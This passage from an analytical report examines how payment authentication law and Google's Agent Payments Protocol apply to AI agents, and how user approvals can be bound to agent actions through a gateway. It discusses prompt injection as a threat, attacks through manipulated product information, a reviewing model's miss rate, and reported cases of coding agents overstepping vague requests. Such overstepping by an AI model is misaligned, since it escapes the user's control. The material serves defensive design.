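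Ashurst also names merchant-initiated transactions as a possible route, but this seems doubtful for an agent that works for the payer. A payment qualifies only if no specific action by the payer triggers it, and when her agent clicks "buy" on her instructions, the click is arguably hers. The argument is stronger if the shop runs the agent. She could allow a shop to send her the shoes and charge her card once their price falls below €100, and the shop's software would then decide when that happens. The law would thus favour the seller's agent over the buyer's, even though the seller's agent has less reason to look for a low price.

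Blocking €100 on her card also works with a single known shop, since the final price can be lower than the blocked amount. But she can't use that money in the meantime, and the price may never fall. The exemption for recurring payments doesn't help with shoes, though it would suit an agent that orders the same €15 bag of coffee every month.

Freshfields mentions prepaid "AI wallets" as another model. The payer could move €100 into such a wallet with an ordinary linked code and let the agent spend it. She can't lose more than €100, however badly the agent chooses. But payments out of the wallet are also electronic payments, so the wallet's provider presumably faces the same SCA question at each purchase.

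### Whether an agent can authenticate for the payer

Some lawyers think the agent could reuse an authentication that the payer completed earlier. In Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, the firm's David Tilbury describes two ways to do this under the current rules. The PSP could turn the payer's first authentication into a token that the agent presents for later payments. Or the payer could pass SCA on her own device when she signs up for the service, which would authorise the agent from then on.

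Taylor Wessing is more cautious and sees SCA as tied to the payer in person. Freshfields takes a position in between. It says an agent can't enter a PIN or give a fingerprint in the ordinary sense, but could carry a token, limited in time and scope, as evidence that the payer had passed SCA. It adds that no current rule explicitly provides for authentication by anything other than a human, and that firms may need to ask regulators.

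The cautious view seems closer to the text of the law. A token from an earlier login identifies the payer but does not show that she agreed to pay €96 to this shop, which dynamic linking is meant to show. Tilbury himself says that the rules require the payer to be made aware of the amount and the payee, and it is hard to see how signing up in March could make her aware of a price in May. The EBA's answer on mobile transfers also supports the cautious view, since it allows an early fingerprint only if the payer still sees the final amount and payee before she agrees, and a payer on a beach without her phone cannot see them.

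In the technical standards, the Commission wrote separate provisions to allow a maximum for blocked funds and a long list of payees for salary files, which suggests that Article 5 does not allow ranges and lists in general. This weakens the argument that the token complies because €100 is an amount and a list of shops identifies the payee well enough. A salary file also differs from the token because it contains the exact payees and the exact total.

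So an earlier authentication can probably help set up an exemption or a merchant-initiated transaction, but it can't replace the authentication code for a payment that needs one. No court has ruled on this, and these articles are short and written for clients who mostly want to offer such services.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's answer to these problems is a technical standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it announced in September 2025. The first version mainly covered purchases made when the payer is present, and version 0.2, from April 2026, added purchases made when the payer is absent (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, *Beyond the Mandate*, 2026). The standard is now being developed further in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys.

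The protocol centres on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work between five roles:

- The **shopping agent** looks for products, fills the basket and carries out the purchase.
- The **merchant** signs the final order and delivers the goods.
- The **credential provider**, for example a digital wallet, holds the payer's card details and releases them for a purchase.
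- The **merchant payment processor** handles the payment for the shop.
- The **trusted surface** shows the payer what she is about to approve and obtains her consent. It is the protocol's trusted display.

The shopping agent normally runs on a language model, and the shop and the payment firms are allowed to use one too. The trusted display must not use one, and all the checks have to run in ordinary program code, which gives the same answer every time.

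Google has a good reason for this split. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or a message acts as an instruction to the model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent this, so the protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker. The European technical standards take a similar approach to malware on phones.

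Each purchase has two mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers the goods. The payment mandate goes to the payment firms and covers the amount, the payee and the card, so those firms don't need to know what the customer bought. Either mandate can be closed, covering one finished purchase, or open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose.

### Shoes for €94, with the payer present

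If the payer is there to approve the shoes, the purchase takes seven steps.

1. The shop draws up the final order, J, and signs it. J contains one pair of blue running shoes in size 39 for €94, and whatever other terms the shop includes.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates. Both contain the hash h = H(J). The checkout mandate also contains J itself, and the payment mandate contains the shop's name, €94 and a reference to the card.
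3. The trusted display shows the content of both mandates to the payer.
4. She agrees and gives her fingerprint, and the software behind the display signs the mandates.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares h with the hash of its latest order and starts the payment.
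7. The payment processor checks the payment mandate and h once more. The shop and the processor then issue signed receipts.

If the shop adds €6 for delivery after she approves, J and h change, so the mandates no longer match the order. The same happens if somebody replaces the blue shoes with green ones at the same price. A European authentication code would remain valid after that replacement.

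AP2 leaves the content of J to the shop and its sales software. The mandates therefore protect the delivery address only if J includes it.

The hash also protects the payer's privacy, but only if nobody can work out the order from it. A bank that receives h might otherwise try likely baskets until one produces the same value. The protocol prevents this by requiring a random element in the shop's signature, so two identical orders have different hashes.

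There are two ways to sign the mandates. In one, a bank or another trusted issuer gives the payer a digital credential, and the credential's key signs for her. In the other, the agent's provider signs with its own key after its app obtains her consent. The second way is simpler, but everyone else has to trust the provider. The provider also has to keep the key where the agent can't use it without the trusted display.

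One company may play several or all five of the roles. The trusted display can be a separate part of the shopping agent's own app, as long as it doesn't use a language model. This protects the payer if a web page misleads the agent, because the page can't change how the display works. It doesn't protect her from a dishonest provider, and malware that controls the whole phone could defeat it, as the FAU researchers defeated the two banking apps in 2015.

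Careless programming can also produce a display that does not match the mandates. In one of the documentation's examples, the agent sends the wallet the text for the confirmation screen separately from the mandates to sign. A wallet built this way has to check that the two agree, because otherwise the payer could read €94 on the screen and sign mandates for something else.

### Shoes for less than €100, with the payer away

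The documentation's example of an autonomous purchase is "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". Suppose the payer has found the shoes at two shops, North and South, and would accept blue or black. The agent restates her request as it understands it and drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists both shops, the product numbers of the blue and black pairs, and a quantity of one. The payment mandate lists the same shops and specifies her card and a maximum of €99.99. It also contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, which links the two mandates.

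Both mandates contain the agent's public key. A thief who copies them can't use them, because only the agent has the matching private key. The payer approves the limits on the trusted display and leaves.

Three weeks later, South lowers its price to €96 and signs an order. The agent drafts closed mandates for this order, signs them with its own key, and presents them together with the open ones. The shop and the payment firms check that the open mandates carry a signature they trust, that the agent's key is the one named in them, and that the purchase stays within the limits.

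Here is how several attempted purchases would fare.

| What the agent tries to buy | Shop's check of the goods | Payment firms' check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue pair from South, €96 | Passes | Passes | Goes through |
| Blue pair from South, €104 | Passes | Fails, over the maximum | Refused |
| Green pair from South, €80 | Fails, not on the list | Passes | Refused |
| Blue pair from a third shop, €60 | Fails, shop not named | Fails, payee not named | Refused |
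| Black pair from South, €99, while North sells it for €70 | Passes | Passes | Goes through |

The last purchase is a poor one, but the limits allow it, and only the agent's judgement could have saved the payer the extra €29. Even if somebody has manipulated the agent, it can buy only one pair of shoes for at most €99.99, which is safer for the payer than giving the agent a card number.

Also, only the shop compares the goods with her list, and the shop wants to make the sale. If it accepted the green pair, the payment firms wouldn't notice, because they don't normally see the basket. The payer could still use the signed mandates as evidence in a dispute.

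### Turning a wish into limits

A person's wishes don't always fit the limits that AP2 defines. The checkout mandate identifies acceptable goods by product number, so the agent has to know the products before the payer signs. This works for "these shoes when they get cheaper". For "some comfortable running shoes", the agent can either list every product it has found so far or leave the goods open, in which case the mandate also allows it to buy a €95 toaster. The documentation's second example is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to express, but AP2 has no standard limit for "close to the main stage".

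Developers can define new kinds of limit, and a shop that doesn't recognise one has to treat the check as failed. The shop can then ask for the payer's direct approval. This is a safe default, but payers who set unusual limits will often have to approve payments themselves.

Small errors in the translation can be expensive. The specification expresses the maximum for a payment as a whole number of cents, so €99.99 becomes 9999, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, and the examples for a total budget use whole dollars. Software that read 9999 as euros would raise the limit a hundredfold. The trusted display should reveal such a mistake if it interprets the number the same way as the firms that check the mandate, and if the payer checks the amount shown.

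In the direct mode, the shop signs J, so her display can show data that the agent can't alter. An open mandate has no such data, because the agent writes the limits. The display shows them accurately, but she has to notice if they differ from what she asked for. The experiments with changed account numbers suggest that many people won't. A list of shops, product numbers, dates and maximum amounts is also harder to check than one IBAN.

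The protocol recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The examples in its documentation last an hour, which would probably be too short for someone waiting for a sale. A three-month mandate would be more useful to that person but would also give an attacker more time to misuse it.

### How the mandates compare with Article 5

| | Code under Article 5 | Closed mandate | Open mandate |
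|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Exact | Exact | A maximum, if the mandate sets one |
| Payee | One | One | A list, if the mandate contains one |
| Goods | Not covered | The shop's signed order | A list of products, if the mandate contains one |
| Last decision | Payer | Payer | Agent |
| Reuse | The PSP must refuse it | Tied to one order | Depends partly on the agent's software |

A closed mandate approved by the payer binds the amount and the payee, as European law requires, and the hash also binds the goods. It does not automatically count as SCA, because the law places that duty on the payer's PSP. If the payer's bank has issued the credential and checks the two elements and the signature, a closed mandate could probably meet Article 5. If the agent's provider checks her fingerprint and signs with its own key, the bank has to rely on the provider's statement that she approved the payment.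 The bank would then need an arrangement for the provider to authenticate on its behalf, and the coming Payment Services Regulation requires an outsourcing agreement for that.

AP2 includes dynamic linking in its glossary but doesn't specify how a mandate should achieve it. The issuer can still require its own authentication through 3-D Secure, which the payer completes on the trusted display or in her bank's app, so she may have to approve the same €94 payment twice.

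An open mandate doesn't meet Article 5 unless it names one shop and one exact price, which leaves the agent little to decide. It works much better as evidence of consent, because it records the limits precisely and is signed by the payer or her provider. A bank could offer terms that make such a mandate the agreed form of consent, and then rely on an exemption from strong customer authentication. This would at least settle disputes about price.

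The last row of the table concerns a weakness in the open mandate. Under the protocol, the agent's software must not use a single-purchase mandate for a second order unless it has a signed receipt showing that the first attempt failed. This part of the software must not use a language model. The payment firms may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. It is odd that the specification relies on the agent's own software to prevent reuse, since elsewhere it treats the agent as a potential attacker.

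An open mandate for repeated purchases can set a frequency, a maximum number and a total budget. Under the EBA's published answers, a permission for merchant-initiated transactions needs none of these. An open payment mandate with a €300 budget and an end date would therefore protect the payer better than a permission without such limits, which European law already accepts.

### When the signatures are valid and the purchase is wrong

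Aviv and colleagues, from Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, published a security analysis of version 0.2 in August 2026. They assumed that the cryptography works and that nobody can forge a mandate, but still found 48 threats. They considered five ways of deploying the protocol, and rated eight of the threats as high in at least one of them. Their main conclusion is that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if somebody has manipulated the information the agent relied on.

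The mandates protect a purchase from the moment of signing. They do not cover the product descriptions, search results and messages that the agent reads beforehand. Something very similar happened with bank transfers, where fraudsters now mostly deceive the payer instead of changing the payment order. When an agent makes the purchase, a fraudster can try to mislead the agent instead, and the payer may never see the false information.

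The researchers had no access to a complete public deployment of the protocol, so they built their own and demonstrated the high-rated threats on it. They showed that these failures can happen, but didn't measure how often they would happen with real shops and banks. A commercial service might have fraud monitoring and other defences that a test system lacks. But the general conclusion follows from what the signatures cover, so it doesn't depend on the test system.

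It also applies differently to the two modes. A payer who is present sees the final shop, price and goods, and may notice that something is wrong, while an absent payer can rely only on the limits she set. Aviv and colleagues include enforcing the limits of an open mandate in their security requirements, but they do not assume that the limits express what the user meant.

Earlier research they cite examined several agent payment protocols and found that none fully ensured both that the payer had authorised a purchase and that someone was accountable for its settlement. The problem is therefore not limited to Google's design.

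### Card networks

Mastercard's scheme is called "Agent Pay", and Visa's is called "Intelligent Commerce". Freshfields says that, in general, the card networks' initiatives give the agent a secure, single-purpose token in place of the card number, and the payer can control how much the agent may spend and how it may use the token. Some models admit only registered agents.

This kind of token is like an open payment mandate whose limits the card system enforces. It can stop a payment of €104, but it doesn't by itself show that the shoes are the ones she wanted.

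Connecting an agent to a payer's card requires particular care. Thieves have exploited the equivalent step in mobile wallets, and a thief could similarly exploit this one by registering his own agent on her card. Dynamic linking wouldn't prevent this, because connecting an agent is not a payment. An issuer could still choose to tie the payer's approval to the specific agent and its spending limit.

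### European pilots

In March 2026 Osborne Clarke described agent payments in the EU as pilots, but saw signs that companies were aiming for full services as early as that year. Its article doesn't explain how individual pilots handled SCA. For future services, the firm recommends limits on amounts and frequency, lists of permitted payees, and rules for when the agent must return to the payer for SCA. It also recommends keeping a record of who consented, what the mandate contained and what the agent did. The firm expects the outcome of disputes to depend on whether the payer authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it.

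WE BUILD, a consortium that runs a large pilot of the EU's digital identity wallet, argues that agents and merchants must each be able to confirm that the other is genuine. According to the trade-press site nocash.ro, the consortium warns that failures here could lead to significant fraud at scale, and wants to use the cryptography and credentials already built into the EU's identity framework. Such checks could help with the trusted list and with named shops in a mandate. They would catch an impostor using North's name, but not a genuine shop that sells bad shoes.

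### Statements by regulators

EU supervisors have begun to discuss payments by AI agents. At a February 2026 meeting of the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators, a network of supervisors, the payment company Stripe named SCA, fraud and the allocation of liability as policy issues, according to *EFIF SoCs meeting February 2026* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities markets supervisor. These were Stripe's points and not a position of the forum.

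Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* reports that in November 2025 the EBA found no significant contradictions between the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence) and EU banking and payments laws, and saw no immediate need for new or revised guidelines. This finding doesn't settle whether an agent can authenticate for a payer.

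The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has said it will continue to rely on existing laws for AI in financial services, according to Ashurst. A joint forum of the authority and three other British regulators has asked for views on AI agents and the regulatory problems they raise. Pinsent Masons finds no guidance on who is liable when an agent orders too much, pays the wrong merchant or misreads an instruction.

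The EU's payment reform was not written with agents in mind either. Ashurst found only one reference to AI in the draft texts it examined, and it concerned fraud prevention. The EBA's new technical standards are a better opportunity to state whether a maximum price and a list of named shops can ever replace one amount and one payee, and what a PSP would have to show the payer before she leaves the rest to an agent.

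## Binding an approval to an agent action that is not a payment

An AI agent with access to a mailbox or a company's servers can do serious harm without moving any money. It might send a customer list to the wrong person, delete the only copy of a report, or give a stranger access to the payroll. PSD2's dynamic linking duty doesn't cover these actions, and an email has no amount or payee to link an approval to. To apply the rule to such actions, someone must first decide which details of each one an approval must cover.

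A payment approval covers who gets the money and how much they get. Most other actions have rough equivalents.

| Action | Who or what it affects | Extent | Details that are easy to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Every recipient | The text and the attachments | Hidden copies, the reply address |
| Delete files | The people who use them | The exact files and versions | Whether anyone can restore them |
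| Change access rights | The person or group who gets access | The data, and what they may do with it | An end date, the right to let others in |
| Deploy code | The system that will run it | The exact version and its settings | Other software that the code downloads |

Other agent actions match payments only loosely. Euros form a single scale, so a bank can refuse every transfer above €1,000 without knowing anything else about it. No such scale exists for comparing a week's access to the payroll with an hour's control of the website. Designers also need to list the details an approval is bound to for every tool an agent can use, whereas European legislators needed only one list for all payments.

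### Article 5(1), point by point

Under point (a), the payer has to be aware of the amount and the payee. For an agent's action, the user would have to see every detail that determines what the action does. An amount and a payee fit on any phone screen, but an email can fill several. The user may also have nothing to compare the screen with. A payer can check her bank's display against the bookshop's invoice, but she may be reading the agent's email for the first time. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, points out that people instruct agents through email threads, pictures and voice messages. These show what the user has agreed to much less clearly than a click on a button does.

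Point (b) requires a code specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to. The equivalent for an agent is a signature valid for one complete call, meaning the tool the agent wants to use and all the values it passes to that tool. Unlike payments, agent actions have no short list of fields that works for every case. If designers pick the fields one by one, an attacker can alter any they forgot. Covering the whole call is safer and, with a hash, takes little computation. But some calls contain values that change by themselves, such as the time of the request, and every such change would needlessly void the approval, so somebody has to decide for each tool which of these values to leave out.

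Under point (c), the code that the PSP accepts has to match what the payer originally agreed to. For an agent, the software that carries out the action has to compare the approval with the action it is about to run. In a bank transfer, the bank makes this comparison, and malware on the payer's computer can't move the money without the bank. An agent often runs on the same machine as its tools and may hold the passwords for them, in which case it can send an email without asking anybody. The check protects the user only if it runs in software that the agent can't alter and the agent has no other way to reach the mailbox.

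Point (d) voids the code if the amount or the payee changes. The most direct equivalent for an agent action is to void the approval if the call changes in any way. This loses more of the original protection than the equivalents of the other three points, because the same call can have a different effect later. A transfer of €120 to a given account does the same thing at ten o'clock and at eleven, but "Delete everything in this folder" does something different once a colleague has saved a file there, and the approval remains valid because the call hasn't changed.

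The European Commission added two protections that carry over more easily to agent actions. Article 5(2) protects the information the payer sees, so an agent must not control the approval screen. Article 4 lets a payment service provider accept an authentication code only once. Neither article sets an expiry for an unused code, but an agent approval needs one because the files and systems around a pending action keep changing.

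### From proposal to execution

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a design that meets these requirements and notes that earlier designs, including one from Microsoft, rest on the same idea. A gateway, ordinary program code on a separate computer, stands between the agent and its tools and holds the passwords for them. In slightly simplified form, an approval takes six steps.

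1. The agent proposes a call, for example to the email tool, and the gateway holds it back.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form m, adds a fresh random number r and an expiry time e, and stores all three.
3. The gateway produces the approval screen from m and shows it to the user on her phone.
4. She agrees and gives her fingerprint. Her phone signs the hash of what the gateway stored:

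   h = H(m, r, e)

   s = Sign(private key, h)

5. The gateway checks that s is a valid signature for h, that e hasn't passed and that nobody has used the approval before. It then marks the approval as used.
6. The gateway carries out the stored call m. It ignores anything the agent has sent in the meantime.

The standard form is necessary because software can write the same call in several ways. Listing an email's recipient before or after its subject doesn't change the email, but it does change the hash of the text. Kodathala and colleagues use a published scheme that turns equivalent data into identical text. However, such a scheme does not account for what a particular tool does with the data. If the agent names no sending account and the email tool uses a default, the gateway should write that account into m. Otherwise somebody could change the default after the user has approved the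 email.

If the agent explains why it proposes the action, the gateway can show the explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted, but the explanation is not part of m. Different calls must also look different on the screen. If a phone cuts addresses off after 20 characters, orders@northgate-supplies and orders@northgate-support look the same, and the user can't tell which one she is approving.

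The phone signs h without displaying m, as with an ordinary passkey. She saw the right email only if the gateway showed it correctly, so the signature is better evidence of what her device did than of what she knew.

The gateway has to check the approval and mark it as used in a single indivisible step. Otherwise, when two copies of the same request arrive milliseconds apart, the gateway can find the approval unused both times and let both through. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for the company ChainIT, describes the same problem with spending limits, where two simultaneous payments are checked against the same balance and each seems to fit. The paper covers only payments, and its remedy is also a short-lived credential that works once and for one exact transaction.

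The order of steps 5 and 6 matters if the gateway crashes between them. If it marks the approval first, the email may never be sent and the user has to approve it again, whereas if it sends first, the email may go out twice. Marking the approval first is usually better because a missing email is easier to fix than a duplicate, and the case for this order is even clearer for deletions or changes to access rights.

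In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, binding stopped anyone from using an approval twice or for a different call. A trusted display also made approvers far more likely to refuse an action that the agent had misdescribed. However, the approvers were all simulations or language models, not people.

### An email, field by field

Suppose the user runs a joinery and asks her agent to send a customer a quote for a kitchen, with a copy to her business partner and a blind copy to her bookkeeper.

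| Field | What she approves | What could happen if the approval left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Sending account | Her business account | The email goes out from her private account |
| To | The customer | A competitor gets the quote instead |
| Copy | Her business partner | Somebody else receives it too |
| Hidden copy | Her bookkeeper | Somebody else receives it too, and the customer can't see that |
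| Reply address | None, so replies come to her | The customer's answer goes to a stranger |
| Subject and text | The full wording | The price or the delivery date changes |
| Attachment | The file's name and the hash of its content | A different file goes out under the same name |
| Sending time | Immediately | The quote arrives weeks late |

The approval has to cover all eight fields, including the reply address that the agent left empty. A gateway that checked only the fields the agent filled in would miss a reply address that somebody added later.

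Including a field in the signature is much easier than getting the user to look at it. If the signature covers a field that the screen leaves out, that field is protected only against changes made after signing. If the agent had put a stranger in an email's bcc field from the start, the user's signature would be valid for that email. The screen should therefore show bcc recipients as prominently as the others, and perhaps state how many people will receive the message.

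The attachment needs different treatment because a person can't tell from a hash what a file contains. The gateway can keep its own copy of the file, let her open that copy on her phone, and attach the same copy to the email. If the agent later replaces the original on her computer, the customer still gets the version she saw.

Even a complete approval doesn't determine who reads the email. If the partner's address is a mailing list, the mail server looks up its members at delivery, and an administrator may have added someone since the user approved. The gateway could look up the members before approval and address the email to each of them, if it has access to the list. The content can also change after approval if the email links to a shared document instead of attaching it. The hash covers only the link, so the document's owner can change the price in it a month later.

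### When the same request has a different result

The mailing list is a mild case of a general problem. Binding guarantees that the gateway runs the call the user approved, but she cares about its effects, which can depend on things outside the call.

Suppose that at 10:00 she approves installing the latest version of her web shop's software, which is then 4.1. The developers release 4.2 at 10:20, and the installation starts at 10:30. The request is the same, but she gets software that hadn't been released when she approved the request. The gateway can prevent this by replacing "latest" with "4.1" and the hash of that version before it asks her. The approval is then bound to that version, but not to what the software does with her data.

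Some commands have no fixed value to insert. "Archive every customer without an order since 2023" depends on the whole customer database. The gateway could include a hash of the database in the approval and run the command only if nothing has changed. On a busy system this would void most approvals before the user gave them. If changes occur at random, λ times an hour on average, and she takes t hours to respond, the chance that her approval is still valid is

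e^(−λt)

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With six changes an hour and a response after ten minutes, the chance is only 37%. If the gateway watches only the order dates that the command uses, and these change once every five hours, the chance is about 97%.

A database can also run the command provisionally, which binds the approval more directly to the result. The gateway shows the user the number and list of customers the command would archive. After the user approves, it runs the command again and makes the change permanent only if the list is the same. This doesn't work for actions that can't be undone or rehearsed. If the command asks another company's server to do something, the gateway can bind the message to that server but can't influence how the server responds.

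A user sees 40 files in a project folder whose names end in "-old" and approves deleting all files that match that pattern. A minute later, a colleague saves the previous version of a contract as "contract-old", and the command deletes 41 files. Approving the pattern didn't bind the approval to the 40 files she saw.

The rule for salary files suggests a better approach. The gateway turns the pattern into a list of the 40 files, with a hash of each file's content, and the user's phone signs a hash of the list. The gateway can then delete only those files, and only if their content is unchanged. The user sees the number of files and their total size, and can open the list. A file could still change between the check and the deletion, but the gateway can prevent this by moving the file out of everyone's reach before checking it.

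This binds the result but is somewhat less convenient, because the colleague's file stays even if it really was rubbish. A user who wants the pattern to apply to future files too is giving a standing permission, much like an open mandate in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, and she cannot see a list of the files it will delete.

A file that changes after approval causes the same problem if the approval covers only its name. The gateway's stored copy solves this for an attachment, because the recipient gets exactly those bytes, but it only partly solves it for a program. Suppose the user approves a short script that tidies up her server, and one line downloads and runs a second program. The hash covers that program's address but not its contents, so whoever controls the address can replace the program after she approves the script.

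The gateway therefore has to either fetch everything the script will load and include it in the approval, or run the script without internet access and with access only to the files it needs. Software developers often do the first already by recording the exact versions of the components they use. It takes more work than approving one line on a phone, and many people who use agents won't know that the second program exists.

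The last hard case is an action that is too long to read. If the user signs a 20,000-word contract, the signature covers the whole text, and the agent can't change any of it afterwards. But reading it at 250 words a minute would take her 80 minutes, and she probably won't do it, so her approval is only weak evidence that she wanted the contract.

The gateway could show her a summary instead. If the agent writes it, the agent controls the display again. A second language model might do better, but text hidden in the contract can manipulate that model too. Ordinary program code isn't vulnerable to this kind of manipulation and can report, for example, that a software update changes 214 files and contacts two new outside services. Those figures would be correct, but they might not reveal a harmful line in one of the files.

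Dividing the contract into 20 parts of four minutes each saves her no time and adds 19 requests, and South warns that people who face a great many requests approve them by reflex. For long documents, it seems more useful to bring in someone who has time to read them. A lawyer could review the contract and sign its hash, and the gateway could show the user that the signature matches the version in front of her. She would then approve the contract relying on that review, as most people do when they sign long contracts. The EBA accepted something similar for batch payments, where the payer only has to be able to check the list.

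### A standard for signing any kind of transaction

An existing standard, OpenID for Verifiable Presentations, could already do much of this. It lets a website or other service ask a digital wallet to prove something about its user, such as her name or age. Version 1.0, which the OpenID Foundation (2025) published in July 2025, includes an optional field called transaction data. The service uses this field to describe what it is asking the user to approve, and the wallet signs the description with the same key that proves who she is. The specification gives payments and document signing as examples.

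Each description has a type, which determines the fields it may contain. A wallet must refuse the request if it doesn't recognise the type or one of the fields, or if a field is missing. This is stricter than the rest of the standard, which tells wallets to ignore unknown entries in the information a service provides about itself. The strictness makes sense, because a wallet that skipped an unknown field could have the user sign it without seeing it. Google's payment protocol applies the same rule to purchase limits that a shop doesn't recognise.

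The standard also offers a way to avoid converting the description to a standard form. In the variant it describes in most detail, the wallet hashes the description exactly as it arrived, before decoding it. The order of the fields then doesn't matter, provided the service keeps the original text and later carries out only that text. The service must also include a fresh random number in each request.

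The OpenID Foundation has standardised the envelope but leaves the types to others, so the hard question of which fields an email or a deletion needs remains open. Some vendors choose the fields themselves. According to Proof's *Transaction Data Templates*, each of the company's templates defines both what the wallet shows and what the signature covers. Deciding the two together is sensible, because a field is then unlikely to be signed without anyone considering whether the user should see it.

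### The EU digital identity wallet

The EU is bringing this mechanism to many people through digital identity wallets, which every member state must offer its citizens. EMVCo's *Use of the EUDI Wallet in EMV 3-D Secure Payment Authentication* gives November 2026 as the date by which the wallets should be operating, and EMVCo expects private companies to accept them by November 2027. *Payment Authorisation in EUDI Wallets* (Chandran, Lundin and Padayatti, 2026) puts the deadline for banks and other PSPs at 24 December 2027, with an exception for small firms. From then on, customers can insist on using the wallet for SCA.

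In December 2025 the Commission published the specification for this, TS12. The wallet software company walt.id says in its guide *eIDAS 2 Industries* that TS12 is binding for wallet providers. An earlier pilot specification from EWC, an EU-funded consortium, used the transaction data field to confirm payments.

TS12 defines four types of transaction data. Three cover payments, payment mandates, and access to account information, respectively. The fourth covers logins and sensitive actions that aren't payments, which makes it the most interesting for agents. Chandran and colleagues give the example of a customer who raises her daily limit from €1,000 to €10,000. PSD2 doesn't require a bank to link her approval to the new limit, but the fourth type lets a bank have her sign that specific change.

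The bank describes the action in free text, and the wallet has to show that text exactly as received. This lets a bank describe any action without waiting for a new type. But the signature covers only the text, not the instruction that the bank's computers execute. If a bug or a dishonest employee sets the limit to €100,000, the signed text will help the customer in a dispute, but no program can reliably compare it with the change before the change is made.

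This is tolerable for a bank, because the same firm writes the sentence and makes the change, but it would be dangerous with an agent. If the agent wrote "Send the quote to the customer", the user would see that sentence and her wallet would sign it, but the email could still go to anyone. A free-text type is safe for agents only if the gateway writes the text from the stored call and the signed data also contains the hash of that call.

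Chandran and colleagues work for iGrant.io, a Swedish company that sells wallet software and has implemented TS12 with a Romanian bank. They found that a wallet can't distinguish a login from a sensitive action without interpreting the free text, although a customer should probably see a much more serious screen for the sensitive action. They proposed a separate type for each, and the editors of TS12 were still considering this in July 2026.

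Their experience also shows how hard it is to follow "what you see is what you sign" exactly. They describe the displayed data as cryptographically identical to the signed data, but the signed data contains "QUTR" where the screen shows "Every quarter". That translation is harmless. However, some payment requests contained absurd figures, such as 3,711 payments, and the company's wallet then shows "Ongoing" instead of the number, so the customer signs for 3,711 payments without seeing that figure. Refusing the request would have been stricter, and it would be the better choice with an agent that might have chosen the figure on purpose.

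The law gives little basis for requiring dynamic linking outside payments. OneSpan's *Why European banks must act now on EUDI Wallets* notes that the wallet law requires "strong user authentication", and that its definition, unlike that of strong customer authentication (SCA), doesn't mention dynamic linking. The responsible Commission department regards "strong user authentication" and SCA as synonyms. PSD2 requires the link for payments in any case. For an email or a deletion, a service could apparently satisfy the wallet law's definition by having the wallet confirm who the user is, without tying the user's approval to the action.

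A wallet that supports only the four TS12 types also has to refuse an email type, however well designed. Email providers, software companies and wallet makers would first have to agree on one, with a field for bcc recipients and a rule for showing them. Until they do, an agent's gateway will probably need its own approval app.

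## How often an agent should ask, and who bears the loss

Most users don't want to approve every file an agent opens. EU legislators faced a similar problem with small and routine payments. They let payment service providers skip strong customer authentication depending on the amount, whether the payment repeats, whether the payer has already approved the payee, and how much fraud the provider has measured. They also decided who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong. Both sets of rules could serve as models for agents, and each works better alongside the other.

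### The case for asking less often

The argument for copying the payment exemptions has four steps:

1. The more requests people get, the less carefully they read them.
2. Most of an agent's actions can do little harm.
3. An agent that asks only about risky actions will therefore get more careful answers about them.
4. The firm that decides which actions are risky benefits from asking less, so it should keep that freedom only while audited results stay good.

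Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. These rates alone don't show whether users checked the requests, because someone who read every request carefully would also accept 97% if 97% were harmless.

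A better test is to plant a bad request. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in which one request per session was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product. But the result is consistent with the experiments in which bank customers overlooked a changed account number.

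The result supports the first step and weakens the third. Even early in a session, testers missed the dangerous command about five times out of six, so asking less often won't by itself make people careful. The kind of question may matter more. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, though many may have just preferred a different approach.

### Letting software check instead

Since August 2026, Claude Code on most individual and team plans has by default used another language model to review its actions. The model doesn't review file reads, which change nothing, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo. It reviews most other actions, such as running commands. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in only six cases it allowed one that the tester had rejected.

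The planted commands were obviously dangerous, so these figures don't show that asking the user is pointless. Actions that are harmful only if the user didn't want them are harder to judge. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and the reviewing model let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the model had identified the danger but had treated a vague earlier request as permission. For example, a request to clean up a code change doesn't cover overwriting the code's shared history.

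When an approval is bound to the exact action, nobody has to guess what the user's words cover. Software is well suited to stopping actions that hardly anyone would want, but only the user knows which of the others she wants. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### A fraud rate for agents

A payment service provider may skip strong customer authentication for low-risk payments only while its fraud rate stays below a limit. A similar arrangement for agents would need four things.

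| | Payments | Agent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of harm | Euros | Cost of repair, or a separate count for each type of action |
| Count of bad actions | Value of unauthorised or fraudulent payments | Complaints, plus a random sample of unapproved actions |
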